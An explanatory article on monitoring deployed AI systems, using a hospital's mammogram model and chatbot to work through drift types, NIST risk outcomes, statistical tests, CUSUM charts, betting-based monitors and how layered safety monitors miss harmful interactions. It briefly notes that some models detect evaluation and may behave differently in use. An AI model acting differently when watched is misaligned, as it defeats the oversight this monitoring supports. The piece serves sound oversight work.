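# What Post-Deployment Monitoring and Drift Detection Can Establish About AI Risk, and What Needs Separate Assurance

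## Post-deployment monitoring and its place in risk management

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated measurement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system after an organisation has put it into use. A hospital may count how many patients a diagnostic model flags each week. A bank may compare a credit model's predicted defaults with actual defaults, and a company with a chatbot may grade a sample of its answers every month. Organisations use the results to check whether the system still works and to help decide whether to keep, change or withdraw it.

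Post-deployment monitoring is older than modern AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to the automated quality checks that software engineers had widely adopted by 2008 and later extended to machine learning. AI is harder to monitor because a model can give wrong answers while running without any error, whereas a web server usually returns an error when it fails. Operators of a model therefore have to measure the quality of its answers as well as check that the system is running.

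Testing before release does not remove the need for monitoring. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, as Rao and colleagues point out, and cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment from the US Food and Drug Administration, makes a similar point about medical devices: tests on past data and fixed benchmarks help to establish how a device performs at the start, but they are not designed to predict its behaviour in a changing clinic.

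### What counts as monitoring

Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so a pilot in a single ward counts. They define monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data gathering. A single check after release would meet that definition, but detecting drift takes at least two measurements because drift is change over time.

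They sort monitoring into six categories, drawn from workshops and published literature, and attach a question to each. The table lists these questions with examples from an imaginary hospital that uses two AI systems. One scores mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and recommends which women to recall for further tests. The other is a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments and preparation for surgery. An outside company runs the chatbot's language model, which the hospital reaches through an endpoint, a network address where a provider serves a particular model to customers.

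| Category | Question | What the hospital might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of women the model recommends for recall; share of chatbot answers that match hospital rules |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Outages and response times at the chatbot's endpoint |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | How often radiologists overrule the model; whether patients understand the chatbot's answers |
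| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to make the chatbot disclose confidential information |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether staff store chat logs as data-protection law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether the mammogram model works equally well for all groups of women |

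Drift detection belongs mostly to functionality monitoring, since the word "continue" implies a comparison with the past. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The last is narrower than its question suggests, because they restrict their subject to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, excluding economic trends and indicators of the state of society. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop use the term more broadly in *Position*, which argues for more government monitoring. They want governments to connect information about how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and social effects follow. That evidence could help show whether AI harms a population, while the monitoring Rao and colleagues describe helps show whether one hospital's system has changed.

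### Baselines, drift and changes to the model

A baseline is a record of earlier behaviour with which staff compare later behaviour. For the mammogram model, it might hold six months of images, scores and recall decisions. It might also hold labels, which give the correct answer or actual outcome for each case, so that staff can score the model's outputs. These labels come from biopsies and later examinations, and many arrive long after the model's recommendation. The chatbot's baseline would be a sample of patients' questions and the answers they received. No later event reveals whether those answers were right, so somebody has to grade them. Because the chatbot may answer the same question in several ways, the baseline needs to capture the range of answers to each question.

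Drift is a lasting change in a system's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group that the UK's medicines and devices regulator convened. It defines the main types of drift in terms of probability. Here X stands for the inputs, y for the correct answer, and b1 and b2 for an earlier and a later batch of cases.

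Data drift is a change in the inputs a system receives: P_b1(X) ≠ P_b2(X). Rotalinti and colleagues call it covariate drift and describe a real case from breast screening. De Vries and colleagues found that a minor software update to mammography equipment had changed the images enough to triple an AI system's recall rate, although the AI itself was unchanged. For the chatbot, data drift might mean that patients start to write in a language that is rare in the baseline, or to ask about a newly offered vaccine.

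Concept drift is a change in which answer is correct for a given input: P_b1(y|X) ≠ P_b2(y|X), where P(y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input. For example, if a medical body lowers the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, a patient with the same test result may be reclassified from healthy to ill. New screening guidelines that changed which findings call for a recall would cause the same problem for the mammogram model. When the hospital shortens the fast it requires before surgery, the chatbot's usual answer about fasting becomes wrong, even though patients are asking the same question.

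A shift in how common each answer is, P(y), has a name of its own, target drift. The COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, raised the share of patients with pneumonia. For inputs that take separate values x, the law of total probability gives

P(y) = Σ P(y|x) P(x), summed over all x,

so the overall frequency of an answer can move because the inputs changed, because the relation between inputs and answers changed, or through both together. Counting cancers does not tell a hospital which of these has happened.

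A model change is a change to the system itself, such as new weights (the numbers a model learned in training), a new system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot) or new serving software. The hospital presumably knows when it installs a new version of its mammogram model. It may not know when the chatbot changes, because the provider can change the system behind an endpoint without changing the endpoint's address.

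Sources define these terms differently. The FDA treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for one phenomenon, but its educational *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* limits data drift to changes in the inputs. Rotalinti and colleagues classify concept drift as a type of "model drift" and count a new decision threshold among its causes. Under the definitions above, a new threshold is a model change because it alters the system's recommendations without changing what is true of each patient. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. After the scanner update, the screening system needed a recalibrated threshold. A chatbot that gives an outdated fasting rule needs the new rule, and a chatbot whose provider has swapped the model may need the old version restored.

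Performance figures alone are not enough to identify the type of drift. Suppose the mammogram model is right in 95 per cent of images of ordinary breast tissue and 80 per cent of images of dense tissue, which is harder to read. If 80 per cent of the images show ordinary tissue, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 per cent. If the mix moves to half and half, accuracy falls to 87.5 per cent, even though the model and the correct answer for each image have not changed. A revised guideline that made some old recommendations wrong could produce the same fall. Rotalinti and colleagues, who include accuracy and similar measures in their list of metrics, warn that these can signal drift but that a drop in them does not single out concept drift.

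### Five claims that monitoring may have to support

When a manager says that "monitoring shows" something about an AI system, the statement may be modest or very ambitious. It helps to separate five claims, which ask progressively more of the evidence:

1. Something differs from the baseline.
2. The difference is real.
3. The organisation knows its cause.
4. The difference affects performance or causes harm.
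5. The system's risk is acceptable.

Most automated monitoring produces alarms, which signal that a monitored quantity has crossed a set threshold. By itself, an alarm shows only that something differs from the baseline. How much more it shows depends on the detector's false alarm rate, which is how often it signals when nothing has changed, and its detection power, which is the probability that it signals when a change of a stated size has occurred. Statistical theory relates both to the number of cases available. The next step after an alarm is confirmation, which means showing that the alarm reflects a real change and finding the cause and effect of that change.

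In the breast-screening case, suppose the hospital normally recalls 40 of every 1,000 women, and one month it recalls 120 per 1,000. Staff can establish this difference by counting recalls, without any labels. To show that the difference is real, they must rule out both chance and a fault in the count, such as duplicated records. A statistical test can rule out chance, but staff can rule out a fault in the count only by looking at the records.

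Finding the cause of a change takes further evidence. A rise in recalls could mean that the scanner's software changed, that somebody lowered the model's threshold, or that more of the women have cancer, as happened when screening resumed after the pandemic. To tell these apart, the hospital needs the scanner's update log, the model's version history and information about the patients. For the chatbot, staff have a simple additional test. If it refuses to answer more often, they can send the endpoint the same fixed questions they sent last month. If the answers have shifted beyond their usual variation, a change in what patients ask cannot explain it.

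Knowing the cause doesn't show whether the 80 extra recalls per 1,000 women did harm. Some of these women might have cancers that the model would previously have missed, or they might be healthy and sent for needless tests. Finding out requires labels that record which women had cancer. Plenty of drift is harmless. For example, patients may begin to write to the chatbot in Polish and get answers as good as before.

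A claim that a risk is acceptable is different, because it combines facts with a decision about how much risk to bear. A risk can also be unacceptable even if nothing has changed. A mammogram model that has missed many cancers in dense tissue since its first day will produce a flat chart, because the baseline already includes those misses. A year without alarms is evidence that the quantities the hospital measured did not change enough for the detector to catch. It does not show whether attacks nobody has tried yet would succeed, or whether the chatbot could be made to disclose private data.

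The claims in the list need not be established in order. A hospital can learn from biopsies that the extra recalls were unnecessary before anyone has traced them to the scanner, and it can withdraw the model for that reason alone. But evidence for a claim near the top of the list is often presented as if it established one near the bottom. The most common error is probably inferring that risk is acceptable because no alarm has gone off.

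### How risk frameworks place monitoring

Monitoring informs risk management, in which an organisation identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious it is, and decides what to do. NIST published a voluntary framework for this in January 2023. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), groups the work under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's context and possible harms, "measure" covers assessing risks, and "manage" covers responding to them. Each function is divided into numbered outcomes, and monitoring and related activities appear as separate outcomes.

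| Outcome | Subject | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.4 | Production monitoring | Monitors the functionality and behaviour of the system and its components in production |
| Measure 2.5 | Validity and reliability | Demonstrates that the system it intends to deploy is valid and reliable, and documents how far that finding generalises |
| Measure 2.6 | Safety | Evaluates safety risks regularly; demonstrates that the system is safe, that remaining risk is within tolerance and that it can fail safely |
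| Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience | Evaluates and documents both |
| Measure 2.10 | Privacy | Examines and documents privacy risk |
| Manage 4.1 | Plans for the period after deployment | Carries out monitoring plans that include user feedback, appeal and override, incident response, recovery and change management |
| Manage 4.3 | Incidents and errors | Informs those concerned, including affected communities; follows and documents processes for tracking, response and recovery |

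Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring but sets no standard for the results, so a hospital could fully meet it with a dashboard that shows a failing system. The outcomes for validity and safety call for a demonstration that the system has those properties. Deciding whether risk is acceptable involves several outcomes. Under Map 1.5, the organisation chooses its risk tolerance, which it cannot derive from production data, however much it collects. Under Measure 2.6, it shows that the remaining risk stays within that tolerance, and under Manage 1.1, it decides whether deployment should proceed.

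The separation is incomplete, though. Under Measure 2.6, safety metrics should reflect real-time monitoring and response times for failures. Manage 4.1 includes incident response (containing, correcting, reporting and learning from a harmful event) in the monitoring plan. Measure 3.1 relies on actual performance in use to track new risks. NIST also warns that the framework's actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps. The text therefore supports separate outcomes, each with its own evidence. It does not require a separate department for each, and one set of logs may provide evidence for several outcomes.

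This numbering may change, because NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) page lists the changes the White House requested in July 2025, which would remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes directly concerns the outcomes in the table.

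US bank regulators treat monitoring as part of validation, whereas NIST lists the two separately. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued jointly in April 2026, divides validation into three components: conceptual soundness, which is an assessment of the model's design, assumptions and data; outcomes analysis, which compares outputs with what happened in the world; and ongoing monitoring. The two approaches differ less in substance than in terminology. Monitoring a credit model shows whether it performs as expected while customers and markets change, but examining its assumptions is separate work. The agencies generally expect banks to validate a model before first use. When a bank cannot wait, they suggest closer monitoring as one possible precaution until the model is validated.

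The guidance excludes generative AI, such as a bank's chatbot. A framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) covers such systems. It uses the name "Super Intelligence", which US agencies adopted for AI after an executive order in October 2026. Its sixteen components include separate ones for performance monitoring, testing, privacy, cybersecurity and operational resilience. The OCC groups monitoring under "oversight", which also covers who watches the system and who is accountable for it. It groups testing with internal audit and independent challenge under "assurance", which requires the bank to produce evidence that its controls still work. In general use, assurance means justified confidence that a stated property holds, together with the evidence for it. Monitoring records can form part of that evidence if the monitor measures the stated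 property.

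## What statistical theory lets a monitor conclude

A measurement can differ from its baseline by chance alone. Statistical theory lets staff calculate how often chance would produce a difference that large, and how many cases they must check to be likely to detect a real change. It also limits what they can infer when no alarm goes off.

### Comparing two batches of cases

Suppose the hospital grades 1,000 of its chatbot's answers in a baseline month and finds 50 wrong. In a later month it grades another 1,000 and finds 60 wrong. A two-sample test of the difference has four steps:

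1. Staff assume, for the sake of argument, that the true failure rate was the same in both months. This is the null hypothesis.
2. They measure the difference, which is 1 percentage point.
3. They calculate how much such a difference varies by chance. Pooling the batches gives a failure rate p of 110 in 2,000, or 5.5 per cent. With n cases in each batch, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n), here 1.02 points.
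4. They divide the difference by its standard error, which gives z = 0.98. At the 5 per cent level they reject the null hypothesis only if z lies above 1.96 or below −1.96, so they do not reject it.

If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in three. But the result is poor evidence that the chatbot is unchanged. If the failure rate had risen from 5 to 6 per cent, a test with 1,000 cases per batch would have detected the rise only about one time in six.

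The number of cases needed in each batch follows from the two failure rates, p1 and p2:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

For a test at the 5 per cent level z_α is 1.96, and for 80 per cent detection power z_β is 0.84. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent then requires (2.80)² × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.01², or about 8,200 labelled cases per window. A hospital that grades 200 answers a week would need 41 weeks to fill one window. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, larger changes need far fewer labelled cases. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent requires about 430 per window, while a rise from 5 to 5.5 per cent requires about 31,000.

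The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If each patient asks five questions and failures within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 18,000.

Unlabelled data pose the opposite problem, because there are so many of them. With a million messages in each batch, a shift from 5.00 to 5.07 per cent in the share that mention vaccines is statistically significant, though it hardly matters to anyone. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore build a tolerance into the null hypothesis. They define risk as the average of a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and test whether the risk in use exceeds the baseline risk by more than a chosen amount ε:

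H0: R_use ≤ R_baseline + ε

Rejecting the hypothesis that nothing has changed shows only that there is a difference. To show that performance has fallen by more than the organisation was willing to ignore, a monitor can test and reject the hypothesis that any fall is within that limit.

A two-sample test can also help detect a model change behind an endpoint. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, compare a language model's answers to the same question at two dates. Their null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are identical. They prove that, for small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of the first token (a word or part of a word), meaning how far the change moves its probabilities relative to the random variation in sampling. At settings that make the model's output almost deterministic,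 a question with one clearly most likely first token gets the same reply before and after a small change, however often the hospital asks it. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can alter which one the model returns. The hospital can therefore gain power by choosing its questions well instead of sending more of them.

### Many metrics and many looks

Running many tests produces many false alarms, even when each test has a low error rate. If the hospital tests 100 metrics every hour at the 1 per cent level and nothing has changed, it should expect 100 × 24 × 0.01 = 24 false alarms a day. Correlation between the metrics does not change this average, but it makes the alarms arrive in bursts. If one real change happens each month and the dashboard catches it, staff will see about 720 false alarms for each true one.

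The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Running each of the 2,400 daily tests at a level of 0.01/2,400 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a day to 1 per cent or less. A difference must then reach about 4.6 standard errors, instead of 2.58, to trigger an alarm. Detecting the rise from 5 to 6 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about 30,800 cases per window, up from 12,100.

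Repeatedly testing one growing sample causes a similar problem. Statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that a researcher who keeps collecting data until a result is significant will eventually get one (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*). Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate the effect with simulated coin tosses. They set an ordinary confidence limit to be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and it was when they checked it once. When they recomputed it as tosses came in, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10 per cent. Dividing the allowed error rate among the tests restores validity but reduces statistical power, because successive tests share most of their data and the correction ignores the overlap.

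### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, uses repeated looks to its advantage by carrying evidence forward from one to the next. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) is the current international standard for it. Let z_t be the number of standard deviations by which the measurement at time t exceeds its baseline mean. A chart for rises starts at S_0 = 0 and follows the recursion

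S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k),

with an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The statistics package JMP sets it by default to half the shift that the user wants to detect. With that choice the sum tends to fall while the process is normal and to rise at the same speed once the shift has happened. The maximum stops the sum from going below zero, so a long good spell cannot build up credit that would hide a later deterioration.

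Here is a week of invented readings from the mammogram model's recall rate, with k = 0.5 and h = 4.77:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_t | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| S_t | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The alarm sounds on day 7, although no single reading is more than 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. A chart that signals only when one reading passes three standard deviations would have missed this run.

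Statisticians usually state a CUSUM's false alarm rate as an average run length, the mean number of readings before an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a shift. For a pair of charts, one for rises and one for falls, SigmaXL, a software supplier, calculates that k = 0.5 and h = 4.7749 give an average of 370.4 readings between false alarms. The three-standard-deviation chart has the same average, but it takes about 44 readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation, while the CUSUM takes about 10. Individual runs vary widely, and half of the CUSUM's false alarms come within 255 readings. A hospital that runs 100 such pairs, each taking one reading a day, should expect a false alarm roughly every four days.

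Right and wrong answers need a different score from continuous measurements. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives the standard version. Let θ0 be the acceptable failure rate and θ1 the rate to detect. Each failure adds ln(θ1/θ0) to the sum, and each success adds ln((1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0)). If θ0 is 5 per cent and θ1 is 10 per cent, a wrong answer adds 0.69 and a right answer subtracts 0.054, so about 13 right answers cancel one wrong one. The sum therefore drifts down at a 5 per cent failure rate, where the chatbot gives 19 right answers for each wrong one, and climbs at 10 per cent, where it gives nine.

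All of these figures depend on a correct baseline. In simulations for *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data*, a chart designed to average 400 readings between false alarms averaged about 267 in one setting when it ignored differences between cases, which means about 50% more false alarms than planned. Comparing each case with its own expected value can reduce this problem. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* does this for AI that reads medical scans. It predicts the probability of a positive output from facts such as the patient's age and sex, then accumulates evidence that the odds have doubled or halved. The ageing of a patient population would then not trigger an alarm by itself.

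The choice of h is still a trade-off between false alarms and delay. An FDA tool described in the programme of SPIE, an optics society, calculates the chart's settings from an acceptable false alarm rate and then estimates the delay before detection. When the chart signals, *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applies the chart to births, recommends checking the accuracy of the data first.

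### Testing by betting

Any CUSUM will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Where an alarm is disruptive, perhaps because it takes the model out of service, an organisation may want to limit the chance of *ever* raising a false one. Methods known as testing by betting can do this.

The idea is to imagine a gambler who bets that the system is failing too often, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly at its permitted limit. If the system is within the limit, no strategy can be expected to make money. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the limit is wrong. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, turn this into a monitor. The gambler starts with 1 unit, and after t cases has

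M_t = (1 + λ_1(z_1 − ε)) × (1 + λ_2(z_2 − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)).

Here z is the loss on each case, from 0 to 1, and ε is the permitted risk. The stake λ can change from case to case, but the gambler must choose it before seeing the outcome. The alarm goes off when the fortune reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm. If δ is 5 per cent, the alarm goes off once the gambler has turned 1 unit into 20.

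The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 1/δ. If the risk is within its limit, the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler's expected fortune on stopping is at most 1. Because the fortune can never be negative, this expectation is at least 1/δ times the probability of reaching 1/δ. That probability is therefore at most δ. The proof doesn't depend on how often staff check the total, so they can check it after every answer, or stop whenever they like, without raising the false alarm rate above δ.

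With a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent and a stake of λ = 1.05, each wrong answer doubles the fortune and each right answer shrinks it by 5.3 per cent. On a log scale, these are the same weights as in the CUSUM for a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, 0.69 for a wrong answer and −0.054 for a right one. But the CUSUM resets to zero whenever it would go negative, while the gambler's losses accumulate. If the failure rate is 10 per cent from the first day, the fortune reaches 20 after about 145 answers. If the chatbot first gives 1,000 answers at the permitted rate, the fortune falls to less than a millionth of a unit, and a rise to 10 per cent then takes about 950 answers to detect. Timans and colleagues derive the general result that delay shrinks with the size of the violation and grows with the length of the good period before it.

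The test's performance also depends on the size of the stake. If the stake is sized for a jump to 10 per cent, the fortune tends to shrink when the failure rate is 6 per cent, even though that is over the limit. Each bet is favourable on average, but the stake is so large that the many small losses, compounded, outweigh the occasional doublings. With a stake sized for 6 per cent, the test needs about 3,000 answers to raise an alarm at that rate. Timans and colleagues adjust the stake as results come in, so nobody has to guess the size of the violation in advance, and they can base the adjustment on recent cases only. Podkopaev and Ramdas reduce the delay more directly by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. Like the CUSUM, this guarantees an average of at least 1/δ steps between false alarms, but it no longer limits the probability of ever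 having one.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's main test calculates an upper limit for the baseline risk and a lower limit for the risk in use, with the lower limit valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance. When conditions keep changing, it tests the average risk since release, which can hide a late deterioration. After 100,000 answers with 5 per cent wrong, a jump in the error rate to 10 per cent would have to last for another 25,000 answers before the average reached 6 per cent. Timans and colleagues test the risk at each moment instead. Both methods need labels, although these may arrive after the decision.

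A reversed bet, which earns money from right answers, can show that a failure rate is *below* a limit. That conclusion holds indefinitely if conditions never change, but Timans and colleagues point out that it gives no assurance about the future once conditions can shift. This is a serious restriction for deployed systems, which are monitored because conditions might change.

### The arithmetic of confirmation

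The alarms discussed so far concern whole streams of cases, but many monitors also flag individual interactions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold, after which a stronger automated check or a person can take over. The usefulness of the first alarm depends heavily on how rare bad interactions are.

Take a million interactions, of which 100 are bad. A monitor with 90 per cent recall, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of the bad ones, and a false positive rate of 1 per cent produces 90 true alarms. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless interactions, or about 10,000. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is right. Now let further checks with the same error rates review whatever the previous check flagged, and let their errors be independent:

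| Checks passed | Bad interactions still flagged | Harmless interactions still flagged | Share of flagged that are bad | Bad interactions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Two | 81 | about 100 | 45% | 19 |
| Three | 73 | about 1 | 99% | 27 |

A second check reduces an unmanageable number of flagged interactions to a short list, but it also wrongly clears nine more bad ones. It cannot recover the ten that the monitor missed, because it runs only on flagged interactions. Finding misses requires examining unflagged interactions, and random sampling is slow, since a sample of 10,000 would contain, on average, 0.1 bad interactions. The alternative is to run both checks on every interaction and act if either raises an alarm. This raises recall to 99 per cent but doubles false alarms to about 20,000.

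The favourable numbers in the table depend on independence, meaning that the second check is equally likely to be wrong about an interaction whether or not the first was. In practice the errors often coincide. Two language models trained on similar text may both mistake a nurse's question about a lethal dose for a threat. A reviewer who can see the first monitor's score may defer to it, and some messages are ambiguous to any reader. If the second check also flags half of the harmless interactions that the first wrongly flags, about 5,000 false alarms remain instead of 100, and fewer than 2 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. If the second check always repeats the first one's judgments, it adds no information.

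The same reasoning applies to drift alarms. Rerunning a test on the data that triggered the alarm confirms nothing. Rerunning it on fresh data would cut the dashboard's 24 false alarms a day to about one every four days, but with 80 per cent power at each stage, the chance of detecting and confirming a real change falls to 64 per cent. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes a second stage that uses a different kind of evidence, in which the system requests labels to check an alarm raised by the first test. Requesting labels is worthwhile only if the first stage is reasonably selective. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) observes that detectors which respond to any change in the inputs waste labelling effort on changes that never affected the model.

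### What an absence of failures can show

Monitoring reports often say that staff checked some number of cases and found no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

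By the statistical rule of three, finding no failures in 10,000 cases gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. For a service with a million interactions a day, that still allows 300 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the service averages at most one failure a day, staff would have to check three million cases and find no failures.

This calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only 60 per cent, the rate of *detectable* failures is 0.6p, and setting that equal to 3/n gives an upper bound of p = 5/n, or 500 failures a day. If the 60 per cent is an estimate from ten known failures, of which the monitor caught six, the true recall could be as low as 30 per cent. The bound then rises to about 1,000 a day, and confidence in it falls to 90 per cent because either estimate may be wrong. If nobody has measured recall,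 finding no failures puts no bound on the failure rate.

The cases must also be a random sample of the use that the claim covers. If 200 of the 10,000 conversations were in Polish, the bound for Polish speakers is 3 in 200, or 1.5 per cent. The bound applies to the period sampled, and to next month only if next month is similar. A bound on the average rate does not limit what an attacker will find, because an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing inputs at random.

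### Why some drift is invisible without labels

More data shrinks all the limits described so far, but concept drift can impose one that no amount of data removes. The hospital's fasting rule provides a simple proof.

Suppose two worlds differ only in how long a hospital tells patients to fast before surgery. The hospital in world A still says twelve hours, while the one in world B has shortened the fast to six. Patients ask the same questions with the same frequency in both worlds, and the chatbot, which nobody has updated, always answers "twelve hours", which is correct only in world A.

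A monitor without labels works from a record D of questions and answers. Since both worlds produce questions and answers in the same way, every possible record is equally likely in each: P_A(D) = P_B(D). The monitor's rule for raising an alarm can be as complicated as one likes, and can even involve chance, but it depends only on D. Therefore

P_B(alarm) = Σ P(alarm | D) P_B(D) = Σ P(alarm | D) P_A(D) = P_A(alarm).

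The left side is the detection power and the right side is the false alarm rate. A detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate will detect the change of rule 1 per cent of the time. A longer record or a better algorithm does not improve on this. A grader who has read the new rule could spot the errors at once, but only by using information from outside the record, which amounts to supplying labels.

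*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) gives a more general form of the limit for monitors that pool a model's estimates of its own errors. Such monitors do no better than chance when the inputs, taken together, have the same distribution before and after the change. If only the distribution of individual inputs stays the same, a change in how inputs cluster could still be detectable. A test on relabelled images matched the predicted chance performance exactly.

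Strict cases like the two worlds may be uncommon. Patients who have read the new leaflet might question the chatbot's answer, which would change the inputs. Detectors that use no labels depend on such side effects. As *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains, they assume that inputs and correct answers often change together.

A visible change in the inputs may not reveal how well the model is doing. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the model, its accuracy on new data can be calculated from labelled old data and unlabelled new data only if these determine the new relation between inputs and correct answers. The paper also shows that two common assumptions about that relation give conflicting accuracy estimates from the same data.

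In the breast-screening example, the same rise in recalls can imply very different numbers of errors. Suppose that before the change, 10 women in every 1,000 have cancer, and the model recalls 40 women, nine with cancer and 31 healthy. The recall rate then rises to 120 per 1,000, and the monitor records nothing else. If a recalled woman is as likely to have cancer as before, 27 of the 120 have cancer, and the model makes about 94 errors per 1,000 women, nearly all of them needless recalls. If instead cancer has become more common and the model still recalls the same proportions of women with and without it, 92 of the 120 have cancer, and there are about 38 errors. The scanner update that Rotalinti and colleagues describe fits neither assumption. If the women's health had not changed and the model still found nine cancers, 111 of the 120 would be healthy.

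Tracing a change to its cause is difficult for a similar reason. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a model that divides a system's risk among its data, hardware and algorithms, but they concede that the system's behaviour alone may not be enough to determine the division.

### What assumptions and labels restore

Label-free monitoring can still be useful despite the proof. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) rightly argues that a detector without labels can detect more than changes in the inputs, particularly when its users can make assumptions. For example, if each disease looks the same as before but its frequency changes, the correct diagnosis for an ambiguous scan changes too, and a monitor can infer this from the scans alone. The inference depends on whether the assumption of constant appearance holds. The table lists five assumptions that label-free methods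 use and a way each could fail at the hospital.

| Assumption | What it allows | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: P(y\|x) stays the same, and every new kind of input also occurs in the baseline | Estimating accuracy by reweighting baseline cases to match the new inputs | New scanner software produces images unlike any in the baseline |
| Label shift: P(x\|y) stays the same | Inferring how common each correct answer has become | The scanner update also changes the images of healthy women |
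| Joint drift: correct answers change only when inputs do | Treating a change in inputs as a warning of concept drift | The fasting rule changes and patients' questions do not |
| Stable confidence: the share of low-confidence cases still matches the error rate | Reading the error rate from the model's confidence | The chatbot remains confident in the old rule |
| Stable false flags: a second model's mistaken warnings are no more common than before | Limiting false alarms about harmful change | Patients send unfamiliar questions that the chatbot handles well |

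Garg and colleagues use the confidence assumption to estimate the error rate on new data. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled baseline cases below it equals the baseline error rate, then use the share of new cases below that threshold as the estimate. Their impossibility result implies that this method must fail for some kinds of change.

The false-flag assumption comes from Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, and raise an alarm when predicted errors become too common. A false flag is a case where the second model predicts a large error but the actual error is small. Their guarantee against false alarms holds if false flags have, on average so far, been no more frequent in deployment than in the baseline. They do not claim that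 this is always exactly true. It could hold in the fasting example, since the second model sees the same questions and makes the same predictions. The guarantee would then be valid, but the test would have no power to detect the change.

Such assumptions are used in place of labels, but they are hard to check without labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of an epidemic in which a disease becomes more common while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Neither covariate shift nor label shift describes this situation.

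A small number of labels avoids much of this difficulty. If the new fasting rule raised the chatbot's overall failure rate from 5 to 10 per cent, about 430 graded answers per window would give an 80 per cent chance of noticing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more out of each label by combining it with cheap automatic grades. In its simplest form, their estimate of the failure rate is

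(automatic failure rate on unlabelled cases) + (true failure rate − automatic failure rate, both on labelled cases).

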